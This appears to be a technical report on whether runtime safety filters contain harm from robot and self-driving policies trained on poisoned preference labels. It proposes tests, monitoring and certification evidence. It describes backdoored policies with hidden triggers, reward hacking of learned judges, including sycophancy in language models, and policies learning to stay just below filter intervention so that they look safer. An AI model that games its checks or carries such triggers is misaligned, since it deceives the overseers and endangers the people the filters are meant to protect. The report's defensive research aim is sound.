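A valid safety filter limits the worst that any policy can do, even one trained by an attacker, which is the strongest argument for relying on physical limits. The guarantee for barrier functions is one example. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for an ideal filter, which replaces an action only if it could take the machine outside the largest possible safe set. A similar theorem in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) covers policies trained on "arbitrary task rewards", which would include a reward fitted to false labels.

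Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, with a filter that rejected any action after which the car might not be able to stop safely. In five training runs on each of two tasks, the car never hit a pillar or crossed a wall, even though each policy started untrained. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of what was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard training methods without a filter. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applied runtime checks to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

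Oh and colleagues also prove that the best policy trained behind an ideal filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never leaves the safe set. This is welcome when the reward is good, because the filter does not reduce the reward that safe behaviour can eventually earn. But when the reward is corrupted, training can still find whatever behaviour the false labels favour most within the safe set, because the filter does not correct the reward.

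### Harms inside the safe set

A stationary car can satisfy a stopping-distance limit indefinitely. If false labels have taught it to wait whenever the road ahead is unclear, it may block an ambulance that comes up behind it in a narrow street. The filter won't make the car move, because a barrier function only rules out dangerous movements. Engineers could add a rule that the car must make way for a siren, but they would then have to decide whether it may mount the kerb or cross a red light to do so, and either could conflict with another limit.

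A few false labels can be enough to make a car treat some people worse than others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 crosswalk comparisons show someone in a wheelchair waiting at the kerb, and 45 of the honest labels favour yielding. Flipping nine of those 45 cuts the learned gap to 0.94, which is less than a progress bonus of 1.0. If the reward model treats these scenes separately, the car stops yielding to wheelchair users but still yields to everyone else. The filter never intervenes, because nobody gets hit as long as the person stays on the kerb. Honest raters with a shared prejudice could produce the same reward.

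The best reply is to write a right-of-way rule for everyone at a crosswalk and enforce it like any other limit. This would work if the software recognised all pedestrians equally well. The same approach can deal with any harm that engineers have thought of and can measure, but a machine trained on false labels may learn to cause one they haven't thought of.

A robot arm could hand someone a hot coffee at 0.2 m/s, well within its limits for contact with the chest, and let go before the person is gripping the cup. The arm exerts no force on the person, but the coffee spills in their lap.

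This example is hypothetical, but Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) produced something close to it on real industrial arms. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, they altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set, so that an arm would drop or misplace objects when a particular item was in view. The arm did so in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs, depending on the arm and task, and worked normally about as often when the item was absent. The faulty movements stayed within the arms' joint, torque and force limits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks bypass conventional safety filters, which is plausible for filters that check only those limits, but they report no runs with a separate filter installed.

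A filter can learn to recognise some of these harms, but someone has to show it what counts as harmful. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that is taught to recognise spills when an arm handles an open bag of sweets. The researchers used it with a competent policy and with one trained on demonstrations that could lead to unsafe outcomes. It did not override the competent policy unnecessarily, and they consider it a promising way to make a weak policy safer.

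### Hazards that the filter misses

A filter can worsen a hazard that its model leaves out. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that kept a simulated car away from obstacles, but cars trained with it hit the kerb more often than cars trained without it. The filter's design accounted for obstacles but not kerbs, so a car could steer away from an obstacle and into a kerb.

Adding kerbs to the model would fix that case. More generally, engineers can list hazards before choosing limits, and a corrupted reward doesn't make a good list less complete. But it can make an omission matter more. A careful policy rarely drives near the kerb, so engineers may not notice that the filter ignores it until false labels train the policy to cut corners.

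The reward can also affect the information that reaches the filter. If false labels favour following lorries closely, the policy can put the car where a lorry is more likely to block the cameras' view of a pedestrian ahead, leaving the filter without the pedestrian's position, which it needs.

A good defence is to cap a car's speed so that it can stop within the road it can see. The cap doesn't help when the sensors have a clear view but the software fails to recognise a person.

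### When stopping is dangerous

Many filters rely on stopping as the last resort. In Oh and colleagues' tests, their stricter filter was valid because the simulated car was always safe once it had stopped. A car stopped on a motorway or a level crossing is not always safe.

Suppose a corrupted reward makes a car stop just beyond a bend, where following drivers can see only 80 m ahead. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 105 m to stop, and so hits the stationary car at 15.8 m/s, even though that car's filter may have recorded no violation.

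Legged robots have a similar problem. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that conventional emergency stops can make a humanoid fall or collide with something while recovering.

Engineers can design the backup to reach a safe place rather than simply stop. They can also forbid the car to enter a level crossing unless there is room to leave it on the far side. Both are better than an emergency stop alone. But a backup that must find and steer onto the hard shoulder needs much more perception than one that only brakes, so it is harder to verify and more likely to share the main system's faults.

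### Relying on a backup meant for rare use

A corrupted policy may need the backup far more often than its designers planned. Suppose an emergency brake fails once in every 10,000 times the car needs it. If a careful policy needs the brake at one crosswalk in 100,000, the brake fails when needed at one crosswalk in a billion. If a corrupted policy needs it at one crosswalk in 100, the brake fails when needed at one in a million, so the risk is a thousand times higher with the same brake.

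How often a policy tests the filter matters even if the filter is mathematically guaranteed never to fail, because the complete system also includes sensors, computers and brakes, which can fail. Even when nothing fails, a policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary can make the machine switch rapidly between policy and backup, causing what *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls erratic motion.

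A policy that explores unusual states may also find one where the filter doesn't work. Bao and colleagues showed that all seven humanoid filters they tested could fail after legitimate task requests, both in simulation and on a real robot. A corrupted reward might lead a robot into such a state without anyone requesting it, though they didn't test this.

Policies can also come to depend on the filter, as the *CBF-RL* tests showed. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with a shield in a computer game did worse without it than an agent that had never had one, even when they lost 100 points for each blocked action. When designers mean to remove an overcautious shield, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes doing so gradually so that the agent learns from its own mistakes, but this would be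 reckless for a car whose shield prevents collisions.

It is best to use the same filter in training and operation. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a policy trained this way learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. If the reward is corrupted, however, the policy may learn to do harm just short of the point where the filter intervenes. The machine would then look safer than it was, because there would be fewer overrides.

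### Pressure to loosen the limits

Tight limits can make a machine too slow to be useful. A reach of 0.8 m takes more than 11 seconds at 0.07 m/s, the speed that keeps an unpadded arm below the force limit for a trapped head. The same reach takes 1.4 seconds at 0.58 m/s, the earlier limit for a free chest. A factory manager who loses money because of the delay has an obvious reason to ask for a higher limit.

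Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, measured this loss in simulation. On a button-pressing task, a policy that knew the true cost earned a reward of 8.96 when the permitted safety cost was 40, and 2.62 when they cut the limit to 20.

A corrupted reward could add to the pressure to loosen safety limits, allowing an attacker to weaken a limit without having access to it. If false labels make a car drive at pedestrians, its emergency brake will operate often and passengers will complain. Engineers who assume the policy is sound may conclude that the brake is too sensitive and adjust it to operate less often.

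Oh and colleagues' theorem shows that an ideal safety filter doesn't reduce the performance of the best safe policy, because it blocks only actions that are really unsafe. Real filters need margins for error, which do reduce performance. Developers can recover some of the loss through better hardware, such as the padding that let one robot arm move 12 times faster. Before relaxing a limit, they should check whether its recent interventions were necessary, and someone who isn't responsible for output should approve the change.

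### Constraints used only in training

A safety constraint in a supplier's documents may not refer to a runtime limit at all. In *safe reinforcement learning*, developers commonly give the policy a cost for unsafe behaviour as well as a reward, and train it to solve

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}] \le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted average cost. This shapes the policy's habits, but once training ends nothing checks its actions. The limit is also on an average, so, as Oh and colleagues point out, it can permit rare catastrophes. If a harmless trip costs 0 and a fatal crash costs 1,000, a policy that crashes once in 100 trips meets a limit of 10.

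Attacks on such policies have worked well. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who supplies a trained policy that misbehaves only when a hidden trigger is present. They tested simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. The trigger pushed the average cost above the limit in 41 of 45 combinations of robot and training settings. The reward held steady or rose in 44 of the 45, so an operator who watched only task performance would have noticed nothing wrong.

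In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered a policy's sensor readings without changing the policy itself. In simulated driving, the average number of time steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. A small real robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of 20 runs without it. Some hardened controllers resisted the attack much better, but on a drone task the hardening cut the normal reward by more than half.

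Neither attack involved preference labels, but they show that a policy can satisfy a constraint in training or in ordinary tests and break it later. That is a good reason not to count such a constraint as a physical limit. The simulated driving controller included a speed filter, but Fan and colleagues treat it as part of the controller that received the altered readings, so the attack may have misled both the filter and the policy.

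### Limits learned from the same raters

Some safety limits are hard to write down, such as how close a car may pass a nervous cyclist. Li, Ruan and Geng therefore learn the limit from preferences. Their labels record which of two trajectories is safer and whether each one is acceptable. Under the standard method, the chance that a rater calls a trajectory with cost $C$ safe is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{C}}$$

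and the policy must keep its average cost at or below zero.

This rule is vulnerable to the same false labels as the reward. Suppose 90% of raters call yielding at the crosswalk safe and 90% call driving on unsafe. If these labels alone set the costs, they are −2.20 for yielding and +2.20 for driving on. A policy can then drive on at half of all crosswalks and still average zero. If an attacker flips 200 of the 1,000 labels for driving on, the cost of driving on falls to 0.85, and the policy can do it 72% of the time. With 401 flips, the cost falls below zero and the policy can drive on every time.

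Li and colleagues found a related fault even with clean labels, which they generated from a known true cost. On a navigation task, the standard method roughly met its learned limit, but its true cost was 27 against a limit of 20. They attribute this to the method underestimating rare, very costly episodes, such as a collision that leads to more collisions. Their fix pushes the learned cost of unsafe trajectories further above the limit, which lowered the true cost to 18.5.

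The problem did not show in the accuracy of the learned cost. On the button-pressing task, the standard cost model was slightly more accurate than the improved one (82% against 80%), but its policy had a true cost of 51, above the limit of 40. The improved method's policy stayed within the limit, at 37.5.

They then added errors to the labels and measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, where zero is a perfect match.

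| Share of labels with errors | Navigation, improved method | Navigation, standard method | Driving past a blocked road, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 |

In navigation, the improved method's error more than doubled at 10% noise, and at 30% it no longer had an advantage. Li and colleagues think noise did less damage in driving because lane lines and distances between vehicles provide clearer boundaries. Engineers could also write limits based on these by hand. Li and colleagues don't report how policies trained on the noisy limits behaved, and they leave deliberate attacks to future work.

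When a limit is learned from the same raters as the reward, one mistake can change both. If raters can't see from the video that the coffee is hot, they won't prefer the careful handover or mark the careless one as unsafe. A tampered labelling tool could also alter both sets of answers. Using different raters, instructions and software for the limit would help against an attacker but not against a mistaken belief that most people share, whereas a force sensor's readings don't depend on anyone's opinion of the handover.

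### AI-based validation layers and shared causes of failure

The same question applies to an AI-based layer that checks a car's plans. Waymo calls its onboard validation layer a hard backstop, and argues that without a discerning Critic its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". If Waymo trained the layer using the Critic's scores or labels from the same raters, the last check before the car moves would carry the same risk. Waymo doesn't disclose whether it did.

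Even a small overlap between the faults of a driving policy and those of the layer that checks it can let dangerous plans through much more often. If the policy proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 decisions, and an independent layer misses one dangerous plan in 100, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100,000 decisions. But if one dangerous plan in ten comes from a fault that the layer shares, and the layer misses all of those and one in 100 of the rest, a dangerous plan gets through about once in 9,200 decisions, nearly 11 times as often. An assessor should therefore give full credit only to fixed calculations with their own inputs, and ask for evidence of independence before multiplying the failure rates of learned components.

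A planner and its filter can share more than labels. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map, and recommends that developers report which sensors a filter depends on. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a fault in shared power, memory or scheduling can disable the policy and its safeguard together.

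A flawed simulator can also cause both the policy and its safety filter to fail. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes policies that performed well in a simulator with falsified object shapes but failed on real hardware. If engineers had tuned and tested a safety filter in that simulator, the filter could have relied on the same false shapes.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines a reward trained on poisoned preferences with a filter that runs during operation. Zhang and colleagues poisoned demonstrations but didn't test a separate filter. The spill filter worked with a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations, not on a corrupted reward. The claim that filters contain the damage is therefore based on mathematics and on tests with policies that were bad for other reasons.

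A suitable experiment would use a task with a known true reward, such as handing over a cup near a moving person. Researchers would train policies on clean labels, on labels with random flips, and on labels with the same number of targeted flips. They would test each policy with no filter, with a hand-written filter, and with a filter learned from the same labels. They would apply each filter throughout training in half of its runs and add it after training in the other half. They would count violations of physical limits, filter interventions, and harms that violate no limit, such as spills. Repeating the tests with small sensor errors would show whether the corrupted policies depend more on accurate perception than the clean ones do.

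If containment works, targeted label flips will increase spills but not violations of the hand-written limits. If those violations increase too, the policy is getting through gaps in the filter. The filter trained on the same labels should do worse than the hand-written one.

The experiment would need many runs. If 30 runs produced no violations, the true violation rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. If 3,000 runs produced none, that upper limit would fall to 0.1%. Most of the runs could be done in simulation, with a smaller set on hardware to check that the filter behaves the same way.

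### Which harms the limits contain

In the table, "bounded" means a hand-written runtime limit keeps the harm below a known level regardless of the reward, as long as the stated condition holds. "Partly bounded" means the limit reduces the harm or covers only some cases. "Unbounded" means ordinary limits on speed, force and distance don't restrict the harm.

| Harm from a corrupted reward | Verdict | Condition or reason |
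|---|---|---|
| Arm hits someone too hard | Bounded | The safety controller enforces limits measured on the finished robot, and allows for the person's own movement |
| Car hits a stationary obstacle it has detected | Bounded | Position error, braking and road grip stay within the assumed values |
| Car hits a moving road user it has detected | Partly bounded | Other people may move in ways the limit doesn't allow for |
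| Machine hits someone its sensors missed | Partly bounded | A speed cap reduces the severity, but the filter can't react |
| Machine stops in a dangerous place | Partly bounded | Only if the backup can reach a safe place or the machine may not enter without a way out |
| Erratic motion from constant overrides | Partly bounded | A smoother filter helps, but heavy use still exposes faults in sensors and brakes |
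| Damage from a hazard missing from the filter's model | Unbounded | The filter may even push the machine towards it |
| Hot drink spilled or object dropped | Unbounded | Becomes partly bounded with a reliable limit on tilt and release |
| Ambulance blocked | Unbounded | Standing still breaks no limit |
| Yielding to some people less than others | Unbounded | No collision occurs while the person waits |
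| Harm forbidden only by a limit learned from the same labels | Unbounded | The same false labels can change the reward and the limit |

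## Testing for behaviour that corrupted labels may have taught

Developers should start with the tests for false labels that take the least time and equipment, because the results help them decide what to examine in the more demanding ones. They can first check how the reward model scores pairs where everyone agrees which option is safe, then retrain it leaving out one rater or data source at a time, then search for trajectories that break rules but score highly. After that they test the policy, first in simulation, then on hardware, and finally in a staged release.

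### Probing the reward model

Average accuracy can hide a reversed preference. Reversing the crosswalk preference lowers the reward model's overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, and in a test on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons, chance alone typically moves a 90% accuracy figure by about 0.7 points. Wu and colleagues' attacks also barely lowered test accuracy.

If an engineer instead checks 100 crosswalk comparisons, agreement falls from 90% to 10%. Engineers therefore need to group probes by situation, with enough in each group to reveal a change.

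Each probe should compare total rewards, including any hand-written bonus, and record the margin as well as the winner. With clean labels and a progress bonus of 1.0, yielding scores 1.20 more than driving on. After 100 label flips, the margin drops to 0.39, but the car still yields, so a pass-or-fail probe would miss the attack.

Tests should go beyond obvious pairs, such as a collision against a safe stop, because an attacker may not have corrupted the labels for those. Engineers can build a graded series by moving the pedestrian from the pavement to the kerb and then into the road, and note when yielding starts to earn a higher total reward than driving on. They can also change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a walking pedestrian with a wheelchair user, and check that the difference between the two totals stays about the same. People who did not label the training data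 should write the test pairs, and nobody should use those pairs for training.

### Retraining without each source

The next test is to remove one rater's labels, retrain the reward model and repeat the probes. In a team of five with one dishonest rater, the learned crosswalk gap is 0.94, and a car with a progress bonus of 1.0 drives on. Without the dishonest rater's labels, the gap rises to 2.20 and the car yields. Removing an honest rater's labels instead lowers the gap to 0.73.

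Larger teams are harder to test this way. With four dishonest raters among 70, removing one of them raises the gap only from 1.72 to 1.82. A neural network's scores can vary by that much between training runs on the same data, so engineers should first retrain several times on the full data to measure this variation. They should also test removing groups whose errors could share a cause, such as everyone from one supplier or every label entered with one version of the software. In this example, removing all four dishonest raters together brings the gap back to 2.20.

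Retraining the policy for every source would take a lot of computing time. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model whose reinforcement learning took 12 hours on four high-end processors. Repeating that for 70 raters would occupy the same processors for 35 days. It is more practical to retrain the reward model for every source, and the policy only for sources that noticeably change the result of a safety probe.

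If removing one rater's labels changes the car's behaviour a lot, that is a reason to look at those labels, but it doesn't prove the rater was dishonest. For example, if the car passes cyclists more closely without a rater's labels, that rater may be the only one who cycles and may honestly prefer a wider gap.

### Searching for rule-breaking trajectories that score well

Probes cover only the trajectories that engineers thought of. A search program can propose many more, using the reward model's score to guide it and hand-written rules to sort the results. For each scene, the useful number is

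$$M = \max_{\tau \in \text{allowed}} R(\tau) - \max_{\tau \in \text{forbidden}} R(\tau)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$. If $M$ is negative, the policy can gain by breaking a rule. The search has to stay among motions the machine could physically perform, or it will waste time on impossible ones. Finding no bad trajectory is weak evidence, because a better search might have found one.

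Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, automated both halves of this process for language models. They trained one model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its faults, and a second to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal signals. One behaviour they studied was agreeing with users who are wrong. After ordinary training, one of their base models did this 67.6% of the time. Retraining the reward model on the exploits the first model had found reduced the rate to 43.1%, and using the second model to cut the reward for suspected exploits reduced it to 36.4%.

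The detector learns to recognise genuine quality partly from the preferred answers in the original dataset, so false labels could teach it to accept the behaviour it should catch. Beigi and colleagues checked those answers against separate measures of correctness, and a robot developer would have to do the same.

Hand-written rules can cover more than collisions. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that control simulated robots, the simulator attaches tags to objects, such as what a liquid is supposed to be. Pouring the liquid transfers its tag to the new container. Written checks test for an unsafe state at any point in the run, not only at the end. A "hot" tag on coffee would let such a check detect the careless handover that speed and force limits miss.

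### Closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording, so the plan does not affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change the next situation it faces. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests examine a policy in situations that an expert driver reached, rather than those the policy would reach itself. They may therefore miss behaviour learned from false labels if those labels apply only in situations that the policy's own driving leads to.

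Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, studied a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. In open-loop testing, removing the reasoning brought the model's plans 3.3% closer to recorded driving, by their measure. But in closed-loop simulation of 300 scenes, at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. They ran each scene once, so chance could explain the rise, but the open-loop improvement didn't guarantee safer driving. Varying how strongly the reasoning steered the plan, instead of removing it, improved both results and cut collisions to seven.

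Tests also need to run long enough for small errors to build up. *BadWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on robot policies, notes that slight changes in a robot's actions may cause failure only after it has replanned several times.

Engineers can compare the suspect policy with one trained only on trusted labels by starting both from identical conditions. They should run both policies with the safety filter on and again with it off, since the filter can hide differences in the actions the policies propose.

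### What a clean test record proves

If a policy fails in a share $p$ of random runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. The bound is sound if the runs are a fair sample of real use, but it is much too loose for a rare, targeted fault. If the fault depends on a scene that occurs once in 100,000, the chance of meeting that scene at all is

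$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{3000} \approx 3\%$$

| Random runs, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of having met the one-in-100,000 scene |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass through 1,000 scenes a day would meet this scene about ten times a day. The developer would therefore probably miss the fault in 3,000 test runs, and the fleet would probably trigger it on the first day of full service.

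### Targeted scenario search

Suppose the dangerous scene is a crosswalk at night where a van partly hides a pedestrian. If night-time crosswalks make up one scene in 1,000, and one in 100 of those includes a partly hidden pedestrian, the combination occurs once in 100,000 scenes. An engineer who tests only night-time crosswalks needs 300 runs for a 95% chance of encountering it, whereas random testing needs 300,000.

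The thousandfold saving depends entirely on knowing which kind of scene to test. With 3,000 runs, the engineer can give 300 to each of ten kinds. If there is an even chance that the fault lies in one of the ten, the overall chance of finding it is about 48%, compared with 3% if the runs are spread across all 1,000 equally common kinds. Testing all 1,000 as thoroughly as the ten would still take 300,000 runs. Margins that shrank in the probes and sources whose removal changed the results are the best available guides for choosing the ten.

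Developers can also select rare scenes from recordings. For Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, Xu and colleagues wrote criteria for each category of unusual scene, such as a uniformed person directing traffic in a construction zone. Only about 0.03% of the driving met the criteria, so finding one hour of these scenes by random sampling would take more than 3,000 hours of recordings.

Failure rates from targeted tests have to be weighted by how often the tested situation occurs before they can be compared with failure rates on the road. If the car fails in three of 300 night-time crosswalk runs, its estimated failure rate in that situation is 1%. If that situation makes up one in 1,000 of those the car meets, these failures would occur in one in 100,000 situations across all driving.

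Targeted search still misses situations that nobody listed and no simulator reproduces. It also works poorly against a trigger that has no effect until it is complete. Many search programs adjust a scene step by step to bring the car closer to a crash, but if the car behaves perfectly until a particular pattern appears, the program can't tell which adjustments bring the scene closer to that pattern. In the *BADControl* experiments, for example, automated search rarely made the poisoned cruise controller crash.

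### Testing with the judgements that trained the system

If the same judgements supply both the reward and the test, learning the raters' mistakes will raise a policy's test score. WOD-E2E's metric, the rater feedback score (RFS), has become both a reward and a test for driving models.

To calculate it, software compares a model's planned path with three paths that people have rated. At three and five seconds into the plan, each rated path offers

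$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

where $s$ is its rating out of 10 and $d$ is the plan's distance from it, divided by an allowed distance. The software takes the best of the three results at each time, averages the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4. For a car that starts at 11 m/s or faster, the allowed distance at three seconds is 1 m sideways and 4 m forwards or backwards. At five seconds it is 1.8 m and 7.2 m.

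Rowe and colleagues trained Poutine on 479 rated scenes, using this score as the reward. They then entered it in Waymo's 2025 competition, which ranked models by RFS on separate scenes with hidden ratings. The extra training raised the test score from 7.91 to 7.99, and Poutine came first. *DriveMA* (2026) also used RFS as its reward. Seo and Joa did the same, and their system set the published record of 8.135 on the hidden test in October 2026.

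Testing on hidden scenes is a strength of the competition because it shows that these models did more than memorise ratings. But the training and hidden-scene ratings came from the same labelling process, so the test cannot reveal problems that the raters or their instructions overlooked in both sets.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MindVLA-U1*, used RFS as the only reward in their model's final training. They report that the model scored 8.20 on the dataset's validation scenes, compared with 8.13 for the path the human driver took. On the hidden test, the model scored 7.87. They attribute the drop to that test's different mix of scenes, with far more waiting and less accelerating, so the 8.13 for human driving shouldn't be compared with scores on the hidden test.

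A score of 8.20 is good evidence that a model's plans resemble paths that trained raters approved of in difficult scenes. It doesn't show that the model drives more safely than a person:

- The allowed distances are generous. A plan can pass a cyclist almost a metre closer than the rated path at three seconds, or stop 4 m further on, in the middle of a crosswalk, and still get full marks.
- The lowest score is 4, even for a plan that hits someone. If a model averaging 8.20 fell to the floor in one more scene in every 100, its average would still be about 8.16.
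- The formula ignores the path between its two checkpoints. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as a route to reward hacking, and its training reward checks every second instead.
- The test is open-loop, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so it never shows what happens after the car acts.

An assessor should also check whether the model trained on the scenes used to score it, because public ratings exist only for the validation set. In the *Driving Intents* experiments, a model called Curious-VLA gained 1.33 points across all the rated scenes, most of which it had trained on, but only 0.15 points on the 100 scenes kept out of training.

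None of this implies that the WOD-E2E labels are corrupted. These limits would apply even if every rating were perfect.

A second judge, with different raters and instructions, can help reveal a policy that has learned to exploit the first judge's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this for language models by having the training judge and a stronger model from another family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. For a car, the second judge could combine new raters with hand-written collision checks. The second judge can be wrong too, so people should examine the cases where the two disagree.

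### Learned simulators and critics as evidence

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what a robot's cameras will see next. Developers use world models to generate training data and to check whether policies are safe. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) showed that recordings which look safe to a human inspector can make a world model produce misleading results, and that a policy trained on those results can then learn harmful behaviour.

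Their attacks concerned training, but the same weakness matters for testing. If a developer trains and tests a policy in the same compromised world model, the model may show a dangerous action ending well both times. Even without an attacker, a world model can repeat a mistake about how people or objects move.

A more basic problem is that learned critics can be too inaccurate to show that failures are rare. *WISE* (2026), a training method for robot arms, uses a learned critic to score trajectories that a world model generates. On test videos, the critic distinguished success from failure with just over 90% accuracy. At 90%, it would misjudge about 300 of 3,000 runs, so its scores couldn't show that fewer than three had failed.

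Learned simulators and critics are useful for finding suspicious cases with little effort, but one used as independent evidence should share no training data, labels or base model with the policy. Engineers should also replay known real failures in the simulator to check that it reproduces them. A developer who cannot show this should treat a clean result as a reason to proceed to hardware tests, not as a measured failure rate.

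### Hardware tests and staged release

Hardware tests should repeat the worst scenes from simulation, with dummies in place of people. *BadWAM*, which tested its attacks only in simulation, recommends that any physical trial have an independent safety layer, conservative limits on motion and force, and supervision suited to the hardware. Engineers should log each action the policy proposes as well as the one the filter allows. If the filter intervenes much more often on the real arm than it did in simulation, the simulator is inaccurate in some way and its other results need checking.

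A staged release then exposes the system to scenes that nobody planned. Ten cars that each meet 1,000 scenes a day would cover 300,000 scenes in 30 days, enough for a 95% chance of meeting the one-in-100,000 scene while safety drivers are still on board. The developer should set the length of each stage in advance, because a manager under pressure can easily find a reason to end a stage early. The developer should also keep takeovers out of the training data until the trial ends, because training on them would change the system being tested.

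### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer should track filter interventions, near misses and complaints separately for each kind of situation. Suppose a fleet's filters normally intervene 2,000 times a week, 20 of them at crosswalks. If an update doubles the crosswalk figure to 40, the total rises by only 20, well within its usual weekly variation of about 45. But chance would very rarely double the crosswalk figure.

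Near misses need a physical definition, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 5 m/s, so that the count doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. Complaints can reveal harms that the near-miss count leaves out, such as a car that stops yielding to wheelchair users who are still on the kerb. An organised campaign could file false complaints, so investigators should check each one against the vehicle's recording.

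The near-miss count can also help show whether interventions fell because the policy became more careful or because it only learned to stay just short of the filter's limit.

### Tracing and rolling back a suspect batch

When monitoring reveals a dangerous change, the developer should first return the fleet to an earlier version that passed the relevant tests, or stop operating in that situation. The earlier version may have faults that later updates fixed, so it needs a quick check before it goes back on the road. Some faults also have to be reported to regulators.

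Investigators can then use each saved reward model to score the incident and a safe alternative. If the safe alternative's lead dropped once and stayed low, they don't need to test every version. They can find the one where it dropped by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding half of the candidates, which takes six tests for 64 versions. They first check the labels added just before that version, retraining without each batch in turn and repeating the closed-loop test to see whether the dangerous behaviour disappears. If it remains whichever batch they remove, the cause may be in the code, the demonstrations or the hand-written rewards.

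Deleting the batch from the database does not remove its influence. The developer may have used the corrupted reward model to choose demonstrations, label new clips or train later policies. Engineers therefore need a record of what went into every dataset and model, so they can find everything derived from the suspect labels. They should then retrain from the last checkpoint made before the batch arrived, because further training on clean labels may not remove all of the learned behaviour.

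## Making the safety case to a certifier

A developer who has screened the labels, installed a safety filter and tested the result still has to persuade an outsider that the machine is safe. The usual way to do this is with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As of December 2026, none of the main laws and standards for vehicles or robots specifically requires anything of preference labels. The developer therefore has to decide what evidence about raters to offer, and the certifier has to know to ask for it.

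### Type approval and self-certification

Under *type approval*, a public authority assesses a vehicle design before anyone may sell it, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design. The EU, Britain and Japan work this way, and China also requires government permission before sale. The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and starts selling it. The regulator, NHTSA, can later test the vehicle, investigate it and order a recall.

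An approval authority can ask for rater records before the first sale, whereas an American manufacturer may not have to show them to anyone until something goes wrong. In practice, the difference may be small if the authority never asks about raters.

The manufacturer of a robot sold in the EU usually assesses its own machine and attaches the CE mark, but for some categories it must hire an independent assessor, called a notified body.

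### Vehicle rules in force and on the way

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is similar but also suits countries that use self-certification.

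Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they will adopt it unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. No car can be approved under it before the end of January 2027. The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

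Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN discussions. S&P Global reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Relying less on fixed tests suits a preference-trained planner, because fixed track tests would probably miss the one situation an attacker chose. But this approach depends heavily on what assessors ask for. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the UN's guidance on evidence was still a draft this year.

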